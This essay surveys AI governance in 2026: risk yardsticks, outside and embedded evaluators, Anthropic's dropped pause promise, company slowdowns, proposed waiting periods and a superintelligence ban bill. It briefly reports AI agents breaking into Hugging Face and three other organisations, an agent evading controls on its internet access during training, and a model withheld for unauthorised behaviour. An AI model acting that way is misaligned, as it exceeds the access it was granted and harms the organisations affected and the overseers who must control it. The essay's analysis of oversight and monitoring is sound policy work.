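Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a cruder measure but easier to check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and an inspector can compare it with records of chips and electricity without access to the model.

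A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get more ability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on one scale to estimate how fast this happens, and found somewhat faster gains than earlier research had. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, far below the threshold. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would also cover some harmless models. A limit on training compute also doesn't account for the ability a model gains by reasoning for longer when it is used.

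| Yardstick | When a developer knows the result | What it misses | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | During and after training | Abilities that nobody tests for | The model, preferably without safeguards, and details of the test setup |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Gains from later training and from reasoning | The base model and a text that it hasn't seen |
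| Compute | Before training | More efficient methods | Records of chips, power and running time |

Perplexity accounts for more efficient training methods better than compute does, because they lower a model's perplexity score. Zvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute for that reason. A regulator could still use compute to decide which projects to inspect, then use perplexity and capability tests to decide what to do about them.

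### Who does the checking

All of these measures require someone outside the company who has access to its models and is free to publish what they find. An outside reviewer can disagree with a developer in public, as METR did when its review of Anthropic's Risk Report concluded that the July models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. But METR published the review with some passages removed. Zvi quotes an observer who suspects, without inside knowledge, that the full version contains figures equivalent to OpenAI's perplexity scores. Anthropic may also have legal reasons for caution. It recently sold shares to the public, and Zvi argues that US securities law makes releasing such figures before mid-December risky.

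An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an extended period instead of reviewing a finished report. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how a company chooses its tests and notice results left out of its reports, which an outside reviewer is likely to miss. The arrangement is too new to have much of a record. Its value will depend on whether the company can end an evaluator's access after a critical finding and whether evaluators may speak publicly without the company's approval.

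Public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute do not depend on developers for funding, but they usually depend on them for access. For example, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's cyber abilities before release, which left the company to choose when the testers started and what they received. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand access by law, provided it can hire people with the skills to use that access.

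The history of chemical regulation shows why public access to companies' safety evidence matters. Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how DuPont toxicologists found around 1961 that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

Assessors with access could still disagree, because they also have to choose assumptions. In the 1970s, US agencies used the same studies to estimate the risk from the same chemicals and got very different results, because they made different assumptions about low doses. In 1983, a report by the National Academy of Sciences clearly distinguished estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it, and warned that mixing the two lets policy goals shape the estimates. AI developers can easily mix them, because a company that wants to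 release a model can also choose the test the model has to pass.

Moving the testing to a public body would remove that conflict but could introduce another. US radiation rules have long assumed that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. In 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption as part of a drive to build more reactors, without citing new evidence. A government that wanted its AI industry to grow faster could put the same pressure on its testing institute, and people could notice only if the institute published its assumptions.

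## Do AI limits hold under competition and political pressure?

A developer that sets its own limits can also remove them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause that had been in its policy since 2023. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models and delayed training later that year, and on 30 November each proposed limits for the whole industry.

### The promise to pause

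The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set levels of model ability and the safeguards each level would need. Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund quote the company's promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

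The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much looser second version of the policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. So a careless competitor could already release Anthropic from its promise. Many people thought the promise was unconditional, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them.

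Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and committed to maintaining some of them whatever its competitors did. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strong ones and could weaken them if competitors lagged behind. Both arrangements could produce the same safeguards, but Anthropic can now settle for weaker ones without having to explain why it is abandoning a standard.

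### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace of AI development. It added that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Suppose a careful company's models add 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careless competitor's add 0.4, for a total of about 0.5. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 0.4. But if its customers and engineers move to the competitor, which then speeds up until its models add 0.6, the pause has increased the total risk. Whether a pause reduces risk therefore depends on how much it would speed up competitors. That is hard to estimate, and a company that wants to carry on has a reason to overestimate it.

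Anthropic also said the old policy had created a bad incentive. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it with little regret. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and said he had never meant them to lead to a voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies to prepare safeguards and to give regulators practices they could adopt. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

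Karnofsky's strongest argument concerns the long period in which nobody can show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from certain weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought a company that paused alone then would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. The next level of security might have required a pause of years, and he did not think Anthropic should commit to that in advance.

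Karnofsky also gave some of the best evidence in favour of fixed commitments. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Once they reached it, the next goal was so remote that the urgency disappeared. The commitment worked while people at Anthropic could see how to meet it, but Anthropic removed it when meeting it might have meant stopping.

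Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They reasoned that if Anthropic had retained its promise to pause and honoured it, the company might have fallen behind. If it had relied on the exception instead, it would have had a reason to argue that each model added little risk, even when that was false. They preferred an open admission that the promise was unrealistic, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they thought a real pause would have shown the public that the company considered the danger serious, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk and then justifying a release would not cause the same alarm.

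Zvi Mowshowitz, who had called version 3.0 a plan rather than a set of commitments, is still not convinced that reports can replace limits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he praises Anthropic's Risk Reports for revealing facts that embarrass the company. But he doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a less willing company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic itself has one framework for complying with California's law and another for its real decisions.

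Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment (making models act as their developers intend) and other safeguards. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable. They are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. The Risk Reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, so outsiders may learn of a danger before a public release. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to remove from the published reports. Version 3.0 requires an independent review of a report only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the report.

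### What made the companies slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped letting its frontier models on research computers execute code. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a decision it later said had "a real competitive cost". The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past controls on its internet access a few days before the pause. OpenAI then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

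In November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help improve the abilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the training delay.

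| Measure | What prompted it | Did a rule fixed in advance require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July restrictions on its research models | The break-in at Hugging Face | No |
| OpenAI's September training pause | A need for safety and security work, after an agent evaded controls | Partly |
| OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour and researchers' concerns | Partly |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Amodei's wish for a higher standard of safety | No |
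| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Concern about AI speeding up its own development | No |

OpenAI's framework gave the company's leaders a reason to pause but did not compel them to. It required sufficient safeguards for models at its High and Critical levels, and OpenAI had already placed Astra at the Critical level, so a manager could have cited the framework as grounds for stopping. But the framework lets OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, so they could also have carried on if they had judged the safeguards good enough.

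Anthropic's steps were voluntary. Its remaining commitments to delay apply mainly when it has a clear lead or its competitors are equally careful. Amodei presents the November measures as early steps that he hopes to formalise over time, while Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them as experiments that Anthropic could end.

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the training delay was not prompted by an immediate incident. But Amodei had plenty of warnings to respond to. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own systems had broken into three organisations, and METR had just estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If managers need such warnings before they will stop, they may not stop in time when a danger comes without warning.

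These episodes still count against the simplest argument from competition, that no company can slow down alone without losing out to rivals. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work during the delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Its shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Many things can move a share price on a single day, but investors did not obviously punish the company. However, six weeks is much shorter than the years of delay that Karnofsky feared, so the episode does not show that the old promise would have survived.

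### OpenAI's moving limits

Both companies' 30 November proposals start from the difficulty of acting alone. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

OpenAI's answer is to limit superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person, and to raise the limits over time. Each capability threshold would require proof of sufficient safeguards. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could therefore rise as people's abilities grew, as well as when safety methods improved.

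To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show monitorability, meaning that people could still follow what the model was doing. Pachocki had suggested one such milestone a week earlier. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), developers now often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and he wanted them to stop at an agreed limit until they had a better method. The article identifies no other developer as agreeing to his limits.

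The proposal would make restraint easier if every company joined, since a cautious company would no longer lose ground to a reckless one. OpenAI admits that interpreting the standards will require judgement, but it doesn't say who will make those judgements. Until somebody has that role, a developer that thinks its model is easy enough to monitor can pass the threshold on its own authority.

### Amodei's five principles

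Amodei comes closer than OpenAI to proposing a law. His essay proposes five principles for legislation on frontier companies, and he wants the legislation to leave states free to pass stricter rules. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of the essay's important passages.

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models too. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

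Every frontier company would also have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, which Amodei compares to banking supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised this, but Zvi thinks evaluators have not received everything the promise implied, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. A legal right of access would help most when companies withhold access they have promised.

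Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. He wants to prevent the extreme case in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding what is going on. He suggests that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model significantly more capable than earlier ones to help improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially, and safety work would be exempt.

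Finally, the government would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei does not specify them, so nobody can yet say which models the government would block.

### How much a waiting period would slow development

A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime. In this invented example, building a successor takes 120 days with the old model's help. With the new model, the same work goes 1.5 or three times as fast.

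| Waiting period | Days to build the successor if the new model works 1.5 times as fast | Days if it works three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 |
| 14 days | 85 | 49 |
| 60 days | 100 | 80 |
| 90 days | 110 | 100 |

During a 60-day wait, researchers finish half of the work on a successor at the old speed. If the new model makes them 1.5 times as fast, the other half takes 40 days, so the successor arrives after 100 days instead of 80, a delay of 20 days. If the new model makes them three times as fast, the delay is 40 days. The wait therefore delays successors more as AI becomes more useful for research. However fast the new model is, researchers can't use it to finish a successor before the wait is over.

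Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled the effect on the industry, assuming that the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement in a model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept to it throughout, would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively. He estimates that the six-week pause in pretraining delayed dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, but he suspects that this figure is slightly low.

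These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of how AI research speeds up that nobody has been able to test. But Lifland supports the waiting period, so he has no obvious reason to understate what it would achieve. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If Lifland is roughly right, a 90-day wait would provide less than half a year of extra time.

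### Is a wait easier to check than a capability limit?

A waiting period is easier to check than a capability limit, because an inspector mainly needs to know when the model was ready and what people used it for afterwards. A company's computers can record both, and an embedded evaluator could examine the records without deciding how dangerous the model was. Checking a capability limit requires measuring what the model can do, and cheating, poor tests and unforeseen abilities can make that measurement unreliable.

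A company could still evade the rule by continuing to describe a finished model as unfinished, or by labeling ordinary research as safety work. The safety exemption is hard to police because the same training improvement might make a model both safer and more capable. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so an inspector there would have a great deal of code to sort.

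The biggest gap, a familiar one in this field, is that a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody still has to measure capability, and each step could seem insignificant. If the rule applied to gains of 10% or more, five successive gains of 9% would make a model 54% more capable (1.09⁵ = 1.54) without triggering a wait. Legislators could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor. The second gain of 9% would then bring the total to almost 19% and trigger the wait.

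A waiting period may also be easier to keep under political pressure. A company knows roughly how long the wait will last and can plan around it, much as gas companies can plan around the yearly allowance at Blueberry River. A capability limit can stop a company indefinitely when it has an expensive model almost ready to sell, so the company has far more to gain from getting the limit raised. The agency's power to extend a waiting period would bring back some of this pressure, because a company would lobby against every extension.

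But a wait is also a much weaker protection because, like the allowance at Blueberry River, it limits the rate of change and not the total. A developer that obeyed it could still build a model that nobody could control, only somewhat later. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it.

Lifland prefers to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, because he thinks decisions based on thresholds and safety arguments require better science than anyone has. Amodei prefers the thresholds. The evidence about capability tests favours Lifland on which limit is easier to check, but a limit on computing power would also slow harmless research.

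### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent systems and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company could face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

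Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said in a personal capacity that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that blog posts were nice but laws were better, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

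If Congress passed the bill, its penalties would make it a binding limit, but it is unclear which systems it would cover. One part of the definition covers any system that can match or exceed human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Depending on how strictly officials read that, they might apply it to products already on sale or wait for a system that beat people at nearly everything. The other part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody can safely test by letting a system try.

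The pause has a clearer design. It would continue until the agency was ready, so companies could not carry on by default if the agency was slow or underfunded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised another US framework for the opposite arrangement. Under that framework, a federal testing body would have to examine each model before release but could not block it, and developers could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline, so a company would benefit from a shortage of testers. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would have a reason to help get the agency working, but also a very strong reason to get the pause repealed.

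Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence was unlikely to pass from the start. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree on even modest AI rules (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

### Incumbents, regulators and China

Some people in the industry made the opposite complaint about Amodei's plan. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that established companies would write the rules and use them to keep out competitors, who could not afford the lawyers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objected that Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy but said nothing about doing the same for officials.

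Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier developers, so the complaint that they favor incumbents is weaker for most small companies. It is stronger for a company about to become a frontier developer, which would have to pay for evaluators and assessments that Anthropic already has, before it had much revenue. Legislators could reduce Anthropic's advantage by paying for the testing, but they could not exempt newcomers whose models were just as dangerous.

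Amodei proposed a defined procedure for blocking models. Anthropic's earlier proposals, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also combined a power to block dangerous deployments with safeguards against misuse of that power. A procedure can force officials to give reasons, but they may still judge badly. Lifland expects decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is poor, but he would still rather have a government make them than the company selling the model.

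Competition from China is the hardest objection for Amodei to answer because he accepts much of it. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A five-month delay, the upper end of Lifland's estimate for office work, would use up between two fifths and five sixths of that lead if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Amodei proposes combining the slowdown with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and on remote access to data centres.

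Slowing down might not lose the United States the whole five months. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slower American industry would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have access to less capable American models. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much China would slow down. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants the United States to pause and negotiate an international agreement.

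Export controls could make such an agreement harder to reach. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), Chinese officials have described American calls for a slowdown as a coordinated attempt to stop China catching up. A shared waiting period would at least treat both countries alike, but each would need to inspect the other's private research records, which rivals would find hard to accept.

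### Who could make anyone obey

| Proposal | Whom it bound in early December 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, for as long as it chose | Anthropic's managers; embedded evaluators might report a breach |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Nobody | Nobody named |
| Amodei's five principles | Nobody, apart from his own company's voluntary steps | A federal agency, if Congress gave it the power |
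| The Sanders and Casar bill | Nobody | A new federal department and the courts, if Congress passed the bill |

The companies could sign a private agreement sooner than Congress could pass a law. But Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A private agreement would also not bind a company that refused to sign. Mandatory limits in the United States would require the support of Congress and, in practice, the President.

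President Trump has preferred voluntary measures. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September he announced plans for an AI Force and an official to lead AI policy. Amodei welcomed the voluntary White House accord with leading AI companies because it encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluation. The White House does not appear to have responded publicly to the November proposals by early December.

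Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a response either. According to Freedom Bunker, a source hostile to Amodei's plan, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of them while Anthropic was delaying its next training run. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. This doesn't show that Google broke its framework, which allows releases after a safety review. Google may have carried out every review it promised.

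Even so, Google's releases are what we would expect if Anthropic's argument about competition is right. Customers who wanted a better model that autumn could get one from Google, and Anthropic could not accuse Google of breaking a common rule because none existed. If Anthropic extends its training delay beyond January, as Amodei says it will if safety work has not progressed enough, each new release by a competitor will make the extension more expensive.
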